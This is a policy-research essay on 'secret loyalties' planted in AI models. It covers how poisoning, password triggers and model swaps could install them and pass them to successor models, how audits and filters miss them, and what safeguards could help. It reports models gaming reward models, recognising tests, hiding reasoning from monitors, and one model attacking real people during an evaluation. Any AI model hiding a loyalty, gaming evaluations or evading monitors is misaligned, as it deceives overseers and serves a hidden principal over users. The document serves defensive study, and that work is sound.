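The experiment cannot show why the models do this. A company may have trained its models to protect its reputation. The bias may also be a by-product, for example of training on cheerful text written by the company's staff, or the models may have developed it on their own. Only deliberate training would make it a secret loyalty. One possible sign of deliberate training is that Anthropic, in Claude's public constitution, asks Claude to be careful about reputational harm to the company. To the extent that this passage causes the bias, Anthropic has at least partly disclosed the cause. Two Claude models also sometimes told users to take into account that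 Anthropic had made them.

The newest models were the least biased at all four companies. They may really be less biased, or they may be better at recognising a test, in which case the figures would understate their bias in ordinary use.

### A lawful secret

An intelligence agency might obtain a classified court order requiring a developer to make its model steer users away from the names of undercover officers. Neither users nor most auditors could know about the order. Read literally, the definition would make this a secret loyalty, because the developer acts intentionally, the instruction serves a specific agency, and the people affected are unaware. The definition contains no exception for lawful or harmless conduct.

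Such an instruction is much narrower than a disposition to serve the agency generally, but it still fits the definition, which covers fixed actions as well as free ones. Who knows about it matters more. The court knows about the order, does not answer to the agency and can cancel it, so the instruction passes the test of independent knowledge suggested above. It would fail if only the agency's own inspectors knew. An auditor without security clearance could not tell these two cases apart by examining the model, and might report a lawful instruction as an attack or accept an attacker's claim that the matter was classified.

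### How a loyalty could pass to later models

A loyal model that only answers customers' questions can do limited damage, and its developer will probably replace it within months. The danger grows when AI systems do the work of building their successors. A loyal model could then make the next, more capable model loyal too, by choosing or altering its training data, writing flaws into the training code, or giving it a good report after testing it. Forethought describes a chain that begins with a single instruction from a chief executive to the AI systems inside a company and ends with loyal systems in the armed forces.

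A loyalty that needs a password can also spread between copies of a model. In a scenario from Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), an insider puts the password into a company's code or system prompt. Copies that read it become loyal and pass the password on to the copies they work with, until most of them are tampering with the next model.

The loyalty has to survive every handover, and ordinary training may erase it. If each handover independently had a 90% chance of preserving the loyalty, it would have a 59% chance of surviving five of them (0.9⁵). Kwon sees the handovers as an opportunity for defenders. A loyal model can favour its principal in countless ways that nobody can predict, but it can pass its loyalty to its successors only through a few known routes, such as the training data, the code, the weights and the rules that shape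 the new model's behaviour. Guarding those routes works only if the AI systems guarding them are not loyal to the attacker.

AI systems already do much of this work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what the companies have reported. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adopts. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of those, or at most roughly one in a million of all records. The paper is mainly about accidental misalignment, but a planted loyalty could spread in the same way.

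### Three conditions for a catastrophe

A secret loyalty can cause a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at the same time: it has taken hold as the attacker intended, it stays hidden, and the model that has it is able to act on it.

Narrow loyalties already meet the first condition. Lamerton and Roger's models showed the trained behaviour in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, and at most 1% of the time when a different politician stood to benefit. Broad loyalties are less certain to meet it, because training can have unexpected side effects. Models fine-tuned only to write insecure code also produced statements that AI should enslave humanity. An attacker whose model did that would soon attract attention.

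The second condition is harder to judge. In January 2026 Forethought thought that tests of a model's outputs could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of that time. In May Lamerton and Roger published an example of a narrow secret loyalty that such tests mostly missed. Pistillo and colleagues add that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish a model deliberately trained to be misaligned from ordinary ones. But nobody has shown that a broad loyalty in a leading model could stay hidden for months from a developer who can inspect its weights, training data and written reasoning.

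A model could meet the third condition by running AI research, by persuading people far better than any human can, or by controlling robots and weapons. Models already out-persuade paid human experts in experiments that Finke and Casper cite, though talking a company's security staff out of an investigation would be much harder. Forethought's military scenario requires far more autonomous weapons than any army has today. Models are closest to meeting the condition through AI research, but people still set its overall direction and decide which models to train and release. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the leading companies expect AI to be able to develop its successors without human involvement in 2027 or 2028. Developers may therefore have only a year or two to learn how to detect a secret loyalty before a model could pass it on to its successors unsupervised.

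## Finding a secret loyalty in a trained model

An alignment audit is an investigation into whether a model has aims that its ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal. Auditors' skill is hard to measure on a commercial model, because nobody knows whether the model has such aims. Researchers therefore plant such an aim in a model, don't tell the auditors what it is, and see whether they find it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this kind of blind test in March 2025 in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. One group gave a version of Claude a hidden objective, and four other teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. The model aimed to please reward models, the AI systems that grade a chatbot's answers during training. It had information about 52 invented reward-model mistakes, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate, and it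 exploited them, for example by adding chocolate to sushi. After an open investigation, each team received one example of the odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason.

Three teams succeeded by finding the small part of the training data that described the 52 mistakes. One researcher on the best team did this in 90 minutes. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and points out that a real model's training data may contain no such neat explanation. The exercise was also easier than searching for a secret loyalty because this model's quirks appeared in ordinary conversation, whereas a narrow loyalty may affect only one conversation in a million.

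### The steps of a black-box audit

A black-box auditor sees only what goes into a model and what comes out. To look for a loyalty, the auditor could proceed like this:

1. Choose a suspected principal and a situation in which a loyal model could help them, such as a request to summarise an investigation into a minister's finances.
2. Put the situation to the model many times. Models choose their words partly at random, so a single answer proves little.
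3. Repeat the test with a comparable person's name in place of the suspect's, and again on a model that should have no loyalty.
4. Grade the answers. Usually another AI model does this, and people check the answers that it flags.
5. If the suspect gets better treatment, vary the details to find out when this happens and whether there is an innocent explanation.

Auditors also have ways of getting past a model's usual answers. In prefilling, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. When Anthropic's teams supplied an opening about what not to mention, the model's reply sometimes revealed that it was avoiding the subject of reward models. Auditors can also make the model write the user's side of the conversation. Anthropic's model didn't reveal its secret when writing as the assistant, but it revealed more when writing as the user, and in one conversation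 it wrote a question directly about the cause of its own behaviour. Auditors can also drop the conversation format and have the model continue plain text. Automated auditors such as Petri, a free tool that Anthropic researchers helped develop, can hold hundreds of long conversations with a model and grade them.

### Looking inside the model

A white-box auditor can also read and alter the network itself. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Some of Anthropic's teams used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into "features", each of which tends to be active when the text concerns a particular subject. Features about cooking were active while the model wrote a recipe with unwanted chocolate in it, but so were features about the mistakes of reward models. The researchers switched the features about reward models' mistakes on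 and off, and showed that these features caused the model to add the chocolate.

The researchers were at first astonished by how well this worked. They then found that an ordinary search of the training data for text about badly behaved AI turned up the same documents, which partly explained the result. The sparse autoencoder did better than text search when the auditor started from the recipe, because searching the text for recipes only finds more recipes.

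A white-box auditor could look for a loyalty by giving the model the same decision with different people's names in it and comparing the activations. If one name produced an unusual pattern, the auditor could suppress that pattern and see whether the model still favoured the person. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* calls this a well-defined target because the auditor is checking whether one person or organisation has a special influence on what the model does. However, a loyalty may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge. A model's training data contains far more about a president than about a provincial governor, so its activations will differ between them even if it is loyal to neither. A narrow loyalty that depends on a simple trigger may also leave less of a trace.

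### How often audits succeed

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the four human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an investigation as often as needed. They built 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours in four models. One behaviour is subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. Asking the models about their behaviours rarely reveals them. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each run, it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right.

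| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, many prompts at once | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, many prompts at once | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, many prompts at once | 51.6% |
| Records of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a second AI model wrote up to 100 varied prompts and ran them all. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than chat. One reason is that the agent often ignored them. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it. The attempt to make models more honest made results worse because the models admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time on those.

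White-box tools were disappointing, raising the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit but lowering it by almost four points on the hardest. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Stronger agents would probably use the tools better, and several models much stronger than Haiku 4.5 now exist. On the other hand, ten guesses is generous. The agent also knew that every model had a hidden behavior, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model without one.

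One of the planted behaviours resembles loyalty to a group of people. The model gives Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this when it could only chat with the model. When the tool made the model write the users' messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. This revealed who benefited, so the agent tested how the model treated staff of different companies. It then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

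### When the auditor doesn't know whom to suspect

How much the auditor knew also mattered in the audits that Lamerton and Roger ran on their models with a narrow loyalty to one politician. Auditors who knew only that the model might have a hidden objective or a secret loyalty found nothing, even when they also knew what kind of situation activated the loyalty. When they knew which politician the model was loyal to, some techniques sometimes worked, but none succeeded in more than 17% of attempts on any model.

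Lamerton and Roger tried only black-box methods, with just 30 attempts per technique on each model. They expect white-box methods to do better, because other researchers have used simple measurements of activations to detect models with backdoors.

### Why an audit needs a comparison

Lamerton and Roger also ran audits in which the auditor knew everything. When they read Petri's conversations, they found loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of the runs on their three main models. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of runs before any loyalty training. The prompts were extreme, and a weak model may go along with an extreme user regardless of who benefits. An auditor who looked only at the raw rate would therefore have suspected the untrained model more than a loyal one.

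Changing the name solved much of the problem. In a simpler set of tests, the middle-sized model favoured the real principal in 18% of its answers and each of four other politicians in 4% to 8%.

The ideal comparison is with a model that is identical to the suspect model except that it lacks the loyalty. A developer can come close by keeping versions from earlier in training, if they don't already have the loyalty. Outside auditors may have to use another company's model, which differs in many other ways. Comparing how one model responds to different people's names avoids the need for a second model, but models without a secret loyalty also treat people differently, often for good reasons.

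Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, built a whole method on such comparisons. They reasoned that a behaviour a model already has should take less training to bring out than one it has to learn from scratch. The auditor collects a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour and fine-tunes a copy of the model on them, but lets only a small, randomly chosen fraction p of the trainable values change. Another AI model then scores how strongly the behaviour appears in answers to new questions. The result is a ratio:

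R = score after training a fraction p of the values ÷ score after training all of them

The auditor compares R with its value for a model that should lack the behaviour, or with its value for unrelated behaviours in the same model. A higher R suggests that the behaviour was already there. If p is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour and the difference disappears. The method worked best with p somewhere between 3% and 25%.

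Kane and colleagues began with five pairs of small models that differed only in whether they had a hidden behaviour. Ten standard black-box techniques could not tell the models in a pair apart, but the new method could in all five pairs. It also worked on a behaviour nobody had planted. Other researchers had used a huge automated search to find prompts that made one of Alibaba's Qwen models falsely state that it had run code. The search found no prompts that made the model produce hostile replies to users or recommend hard drugs. With p at 5%, R was 0.64 for the false statements about running code and zero for the other two behaviours.

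Kane and colleagues then tested the method on smaller versions of the AuditBench models, first checking whether each one showed its planted behaviour. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour in more than half of the conversations meant to trigger it. It also had to show it more often than the unmodified model did, with the lower end of the estimated difference above 20 percentage points. Seven of the 13 models they checked passed, and the method distinguished all seven from the unmodified model. The model with a secret loyalty to Russia failed the check, so they never tried the method on it.

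The model did not favour Russia often or distinctly enough to be a fair test, so this failure doesn't mean that the loyalty was undetectable. But subtle favouritism is what makes a loyalty dangerous, and the check left it out. The seven successes out of seven are therefore encouraging evidence that the method finds blatant behaviours, but almost no evidence that it finds loyalties. Kane and colleagues also did not measure how often the method misses a behaviour or reports one that isn't there.

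The auditor must also know what behaviour to look for, because the method needs examples of it. To find a secret loyalty, the auditor could write a set of examples for each suspect and compare how readily the model learns to favour each one. That would be practical only if the list of suspects were short.

### Searching through a list of suspects

Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, argues that the list of suspects is short. Accidental misalignment can take endless forms, but a secret loyalty always serves somebody, and few people are both able and likely to plant one. He counts about 25 high-priority suspects: senior officials in hostile states, officials in the United States and allied countries who might misuse a loyal AI, and the heads of AI companies. Adding every technical insider with access to the training systems brings the total to between 500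 and 2,000. He concludes that auditors can test a model for loyalty to each of them.

Lamerton and Roger describe such a search. The auditor pairs every suspect with every situation that might activate a loyalty, and runs perhaps 20 automated conversations for each pair. With 20 situations, the totals are:

25 suspects × 20 situations × 20 runs = 10,000 runs

2,000 suspects × 20 situations × 20 runs = 800,000 runs

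Lamerton and Roger think searching even a moderately broad range of possibilities is too expensive. That may be true for independent researchers, but it isn't obviously true for a leading developer. At a hypothetical $1 per run, the larger search would cost $800,000, which is small compared with the cost of training a leading model. Banerjee seems to be right about the number of suspects.

Twenty runs may be too few. If a loyalty appears in 40% of the relevant runs, 20 runs are almost certain to reveal it at least once. If it appears in 5% of them, the chance is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), and at 1% it is only 18%. A single loyal-looking answer also doesn't prove a loyalty if innocent models sometimes give such answers. Suppose the real principal gets favourable answers 18% of the time and everyone else 6%, roughly as in Lamerton and Roger's simpler tests. To have an 80% chance of noticing the difference,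 with a 5% chance of a false alarm, an auditor needs about 90 runs per pair. The two searches then grow to 45,000 and 3.6 million runs.

Testing more suspects also produces more false alarms. Twenty-five suspects and 20 situations make 500 pairs, so a 5% error rate would produce about 25 false alarms. With 2,000 suspects and the same 20 situations, it would produce about 2,000. Repeating the test on the flagged pairs would remove most of the chance alarms, leaving about one in the smaller search and 100 in the larger. Repetition would not remove alarms caused by a real difference that has an innocent explanation. Finke and Casper found that several companies' models are kinder about their own makers, and a model like that might be flagged every time for loyalty to its company's chief executive.

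The figure of 20 situations is the weakest part of the calculation. Banerjee expects a dangerous loyalty to require fairly predictable kinds of misbehaviour, such as helping the principal to seize power, which would keep the list short. That is plausible for a broad loyalty, which should show up whenever the model has a good opportunity to help the principal. But a loyalty that needs a password would not show up in any situation on the list. Even without passwords, if there were 2,000 plausible situations, testing 25 suspects would take a million runs, at 20 runs for each pair of suspect and situation.

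The list of suspects may also be incomplete, because an admirer could plant a loyalty to someone who never asked for it. Still, Lamerton and Roger's auditors did better when they knew the principal but not when they knew only the situation, so a list of likely principals is probably the better place to start.

### Models that recognise tests

Banerjee's search depends on highly realistic tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

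How much this matters depends on the kind of loyalty. A loyalty with a fixed trigger stays inactive in a test because the trigger is absent, whether or not the model recognises the test. A model that chooses when to act on its loyalty could behave well whenever it suspected a test. If it failed to suspect only 4% of tests, about 400 of 10,000 runs would be useful, less than one for each of the 500 pairs. The calculation for repeated runs is also valid only if each run is a new chance to catch the model. If the model recognises a whole type of test, running more tests of that type doesn't help.

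But the 96% figure may exaggerate the problem. A model can consider that something might be a test without being sure. If a loyal model were equally suspicious during real work, and held back every time, it would hardly ever help its principal. Such a model hides better if it suspects a test more often in an audit than in ordinary use, and the figure covers only the audit.

It is also unclear how much the suspicion changes what models do. The blogger cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic used white-box tools and found internal activity linking awareness of a test to a choice the model made in 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. As cheema points out, Anthropic published little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

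A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model mentions a simulation in its reasoning. Good behaviour should count for much less when the model suspects a test.

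Reading the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers is becoming a less reliable way for auditors to spot such suspicions, or a loyalty. UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about six minutes. A model that can do that much unwritten reasoning could also weigh whom to help without leaving a record. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. This makes white-box tools more important, even though they did poorly in AuditBench.

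### What an audit can establish

Suppose an auditor begins with a 5% suspicion that a model has a secret loyalty, and that the audit never accuses an innocent model. If the audit would find a loyalty 58% of the time, as AuditBench's agent did with its best tool, a clean result lowers the suspicion to 2.2%:

0.05 × 0.42 ÷ (0.05 × 0.42 + 0.95) ≈ 0.022

At the 22.2% success rate for the hardest models, a clean audit lowers the suspicion only from 5% to 3.9%. It stays at 5% if the audit would find nothing even if a loyalty were there, like Lamerton and Roger's audits without the principal's name. A clean audit can therefore make a loyalty less likely but not rule it out. The size of the drop depends on how often the same audit catches loyalties of that kind.

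Nobody knows those rates for leading models, and the rates for test models may not carry over. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training may leave unusually clear traces, which would make their models easier to audit than real ones. But planting a behaviour can also damage a model's general abilities, which could make test models harder to audit with some tools. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that across 19 test models, one white-box tool, which reads off the words that a model's inner layers point towards, revealed more about the less damaged models, so it might do better on an undamaged commercial model. Developers could measure the rates more directly by planting harmless loyalties in copies of their own leading models and asking independent auditors to find them.

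An audit that finds a secret loyalty is more informative than one that finds nothing. With good comparisons, it can show that a model favours a particular person, in what circumstances and by how much, and white-box tools may show which internal features are responsible. The audit cannot show who planted the favouritism, or whether anyone did. Checks on the training data might help answer those questions, and might also catch a loyalty before any model has it. But a developer doesn't need to prove intent before withdrawing a model that secretly favours a head of state.

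## Preventing secret loyalties under one project and under several

Audits are meant to detect a secret loyalty after someone has planted it. A developer can also try to keep anyone from planting one by controlling what goes into a model and who may change it. In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe many parts of a process for doing this, but they consider the methods it relies on seriously underdeveloped.

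### Who could plant one

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* names the executives of a leading AI project as the most likely to plant a secret loyalty, though government officials, senior employees or foreign adversaries could also do so. Planting one in a prominent model currently takes a lot of technical work, and other staff would probably notice. That protection disappears once AI systems do most of the research and a chief executive has sole control of them.

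Banerjee and Aarne rank foreign states first, in a ranking that covers every kind of secret tampering, including sabotage that only makes a model worse. Foreign intelligence services have the money and skill for this, and a record of attacking nuclear and industrial facilities. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely to try, but say executives need particular scrutiny. An executive can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. Both rankings may be right at different times. Foreign states may be the main danger while people still do AI research, and executives once AI does it.

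Even one outsider can tamper with a model's training data. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, which let users get past the model's safety rules. But outsiders can't control whether their text gets through a developer's filters or has the effect they want. The later stages of training mostly use private data, so tampering with that data usually takes an insider.

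### One change on its way into a model

Suppose an engineer wants to add 40,000 conversations about public policy to the fine-tuning data of a model that government departments will use. A contractor's staff wrote half of them and another AI model generated the rest. Without the engineer's knowledge, someone at the contractor has slipped in 2,000 conversations that teach the model to protect a particular minister.

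The engineer first registers the batch, recording where each conversation came from, its date, and which model generated the machine-written half. The company then copies the batch to write-once storage, which lets people read data but not alter or delete it, and computes a hash. This is a short string of characters calculated from the file, and changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different string. Anyone can later recompute the hash to check that the file is still the one the engineer registered.

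Recording which model generated the text matters because models can pass on traits to other models through text that seems unrelated to those traits. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes an experiment in which a model with a preference for owls passed it on to another model through sequences of numbers alone. This worked only when both models descended from the same base model, so a developer should be especially suspicious of data generated by the model it is training.

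Next, automated filters search the batch for signs of poisoning. Different teams build different filters, so no single insider knows how to get past them all. The company also plants some samples it knows are malicious. If these get through, somebody may have tampered with the filters.

Two people from different teams then have to approve the batch. If the engineer removes duplicates or rewrites anything, a log that nobody can edit records the change, and a second person reviews the code that made it. Another team runs the training. Forethought wants a different human team to control each stage, even after AI can do all the work.

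Requiring approvals doesn't help if the chief executive can override them. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends "zero-trust" controls, which check every request for access, even those from executives. In practice, no single account, including the chief executive's, should be able to add data or change weights. He could still replace the approvers until he found two who agreed with him, so at least one approval has to come from someone he can't dismiss, such as a security officer who answers to independent directors.

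After training, auditors receive the weights, the data, the training code with its edit history, and a copy of the model from before the change, which gives them something close to an ideal baseline. Their tools should come from someone other than the developer, because an attacker who can corrupt a model may also be able to corrupt the tools that monitor it. The research agenda cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier, a program that screens conversations for dangerous content. The classifier still worked well enough on other inputs that testers could miss the damage.

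When the auditors are satisfied, they compute a hash of the weights and store it in several safe places. Several people have to authorise the release. From then on, the company regularly recomputes the hash of the model that is answering users. If somebody has replaced the model, the hashes won't match. The system prompt needs the same check, since it could contain the password that activates a secret loyalty.

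The 2,000 conversations might trigger a filter or make the model behave oddly in the audit, or they might pass every check. If a problem appears a year later, investigators should be able to use the records to trace it to the contractor. The prospect of being traced would deter some attackers, though probably not a foreign intelligence service whose agents are out of reach.

The hash proves that the model in use is the one the auditors examined, but not that nobody interfered with the training. Weights change constantly during training, so there is no fixed value to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne suggest either recording every training step, which would take enormous storage, or making training exactly repeatable, so that an outsider could rerun it and get the same weights. Both need more research.

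### How much a filter catches

Lamerton and Roger tested a simple filter on the data they used to make their models loyal to one politician. They diluted the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and took a random sample of 100 from each mixture. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated every conversation in the sample from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. The table shows how many got a 5.

| Share of poisoned data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
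|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

These counts are tiny, so the true proportion of top-rated conversations that were poisoned in the last row could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 79%. The three samples should have contained about 22 poisoned conversations in total, so the filter gave its top rating to roughly 40% of them. It also gave that rating to two harmless conversations in each sample, or about 2%.

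Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged sample is enough to start an investigation. That is reasonable when a person can read every flagged conversation in a few minutes. But if only one conversation in 1,000 were poisoned and the filter performed equally well, it would correctly flag about 40 of 100,000 conversations and wrongly flag about 2,000. Investigators would need a second, more careful filter to narrow these down before reading them.

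Lamerton and Roger's poison was also crude, since it included conversations in which the assistant encouraged political violence. They warn that a subtler attacker might evade such a filter. In an attack called Phantom Transfer, researchers told a Google model to love the United Kingdom, had it answer ordinary questions and deleted every answer that openly mentioned the country. Other models trained on the remaining answers, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, still came to favour the United Kingdom. Even an AI judge told exactly how the attack worked could not filter out the poison. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects it. Still, nobody has shown that innocent-looking text can teach a model to scheme secretly for a government, which is very different from naming Britain as a favourite country.

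Larger training sets make filtering harder. Banerjee and Aarne start from the finding that 250 documents, containing about 287,000 tokens (words or parts of words), were enough to plant a simple backdoor. If a filter removed 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker would have to plant 287 million tokens for 287,000 to survive. That is only about 0.0003% of the 100 trillion tokens they assume for a very large model.

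A secret loyalty probably takes much more data to instill than a simple backdoor, which gives filters more chances to catch it. Lamerton and Roger's diluted models each saw poisoned examples about 48,000 times during training. If a filter caught 99.9% of poisoned examples, an attacker would have to submit around 48 million to achieve the same exposure. If it caught only 40%, the attacker would need just 80,000. But thousands of flagged examples from one contractor should lead a real developer to investigate, not just delete them.

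### Davidson's three situations

In a rough research note for Forethought in January 2026, Davidson distinguished three situations AI companies might be in, based on how much they secure.

| What the company does | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits the trained model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stops anyone from swapping the deployed model or its prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tracks all training data in a tamper-proof way | Yes | No | No |

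Davidson suspected, without giving evidence, that the leading companies were at Plan C. If he was right, an attacker would not need to poison any data. They could fine-tune a copy of the model to be loyal to them and swap it for the audited one, without ever submitting the copy for an audit. Better auditing can't prevent this, because the auditors examine the wrong model. Davidson calls it purely a problem of information security.

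Under Plan B, a secret loyalty has to survive an audit, and one that activates only on a password is well suited to this. Davidson suggests that defenders could plant ten passwords of their own, train the model to ignore them, and hope that it also stops responding to the attacker's. Alternatively, they could train in a master password that overrides all others and include it in every prompt. These are ideas for experiments, and he expects Plan B to be insufficient in the end.

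Plan A forces the attacker to hide the poison in data that the company has recorded and can inspect. Davidson describes how an attacker could try this by obtaining the weights midway through training, making a copy that is loyal to them and calculating how its weights differ from the original's. They would then search for harmless-looking data that would push the original in the same direction. If this works, companies will have to treat any data created during a training run with extra caution.

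Researchers can find out which precautions are necessary by staging contests. A defending team settles on its methods, and an attacking team gets more and more powers until it plants a loyalty undetected. The defenders then improve their methods and, if that isn't enough, get an additional security measure, such as keeping the details of their audits secret. Davidson would devote about 55% of new research effort to Plan B, 40% to Plan A and 5% to Plan C, where experiments can demonstrate the danger but not remove it.

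He thinks companies will more likely than not have reached Plan A by the time data poisoning could be catastrophic, because AI will have sped up the engineering. But he considers Plan B most likely if superhuman AI arrives within a few years. If AI can develop its successors unaided as soon as the leading companies expect, there may not be time to reach Plan A, the better outcome. Preventing swaps looks like the most urgent step, since a swap can bypass the rest of the process.

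### What governments and developers could do

Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives will pay for enough of this work. They make four recommendations to the US government.

The first is to stage attacks on AI companies. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into the companies' systems, and specialist firms would try to poison models on replicas, to avoid ruining a real training run. The precedent is a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver, in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The exercise revealed poor defences, which led to reforms that eventually produced US Cyber Command. The new exercises would begin with one or two volunteer companies, and by the third year could be compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.

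They also want the government's standards agency, NIST, to write voluntary security standards that cover tampering as well as theft. The lowest of three levels would defend against insiders and criminal groups with budgets of up to $1 million, and the highest against state operations with 1,000 people and close to $1 billion. The third recommendation is to set up a centre where AI developers, data centre operators and security agencies exchange warnings about attacks. Antitrust law may not clearly allow competitors to share details of attacks such as data poisoning, so the government would have to explicitly protect companies that do. The last recommendation is to fund research on detecting tampered models, securing training systems, and AI control, which means getting useful work out of a model without trusting it.

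These proposals protect better against foreign spies than against a company's own chief executive. A chief executive can ignore voluntary standards, and intelligence agencies send their warnings to the company he runs.

Forethought's recommendations address him more directly. Security should withstand even the most senior insiders. Independent auditors should be able to see the training code and logs as well as the model. Developers should train the AI systems that do their research to refuse to plant loyalties or get around security, and should review logs of how staff use them. They should restrict access to versions without safety guardrails, because those versions would help an attacker with anything. They should also have a team try to plant a loyalty under realistic conditions, to test the whole process. Governments should make all this compulsory through contracts, regulation and legislation.

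A determined leader might still dismantle the protections. Forethought replies that many people who would seize power if given an easy chance would not go to great lengths to create one. That seems plausible, though it is hard to test. It also makes it important that the protections not slow research much. If recording data and waiting for approvals causes long delays, an executive can abolish both and plausibly say he did it for productivity.

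### Several projects can check each other

With several projects, a customer can compare their models. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that the US government buy AI jointly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and use each company's models to check the others' work. If one model hides a security hole in a program, the other two might find it.

Having several projects makes it less likely that every leading model has a secret loyalty. Suppose there are five projects and each has a 10% chance of having a loyalty planted in its models, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is compromised is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), compared with 10% for a single, equally well-guarded project. But the chance that all five are compromised, leaving no clean model to check the others, is 0.001% (0.1⁵). Even if a single project halved its risk, there would still be a 5% chance that no leading model was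 clean.

The assumption of independence is too optimistic. An intelligence service may have agents in several companies, and companies may buy data from the same contractor. If there were a 1% chance that one attacker would compromise all five companies' models, the chance of having no clean model would be at least 1%, about 1,000 times the figure from the simple calculation. Using several suppliers can also give a false sense of security. Forethought points out that several manufacturers of military systems might all use the same company's AI to design them, so a secret loyalty in that AI could spread to every manufacturer's products.

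Comparing models works best when there is a right answer that another model can verify, such as whether a program is secure. It works less well for advice, because even models without secret loyalties often disagree. It also can't reveal a secretly loyal model that behaves normally until it has an opportunity to act on that loyalty. And if one company gets far ahead, its rivals' models may be too weak to check what its model is doing.

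Experts at rival companies could also check a model for secret loyalties, but they are unlikely to get access to a competitor's weights. An independent auditor that employs former staff of several companies could use much of the same expertise without handing one company's secrets to another.

The drawback of several projects is that each needs the whole process, because an attacker can pick the least careful company. Five companies therefore need five sets of approvers and auditors. Common standards would reduce the work of designing the process, but not of running it.

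### A single project needs outside overseers

Merging the projects removes the rival models and most of the rival experts. It also leaves the government and the armed forces dependent on one supplier, so a single successful attack could compromise all the AI they use. The people best placed to plant a secret loyalty would be running the only project.

*AI-Enabled Coups* describes a hypothetical scenario set in 2030, in which the US government puts one man in charge of all frontier AI development. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has those systems build loyalty to him into every later model. Nobody outside the project can detect this loyalty, because the project's expertise in AI far exceeds anyone else's. The military deploys the models, and his robots eventually surround the White House.

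Asking a centralised project to audit itself for secret loyalties wouldn't help, because the AI systems carrying out the audit might share those loyalties. Forethought therefore recommends that any such project answer to several government bodies, including legislative committees and courts, and ideally to allied countries. Legislators from all major parties should receive information about the project, so that the party in power can't keep it to itself.

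Judges and legislators could control a few important decisions, since they can't approve every batch of training data. An outside auditor with a legal right to the weights, code and logs could handle daily oversight and hold a copy of every hash. The project would need a judge's permission to suspend logging or refuse the auditor access, and a legislative committee's consent to replace the auditor or give a new model to the armed forces. Without technical staff of their own, these bodies would have to trust whatever the project told them.

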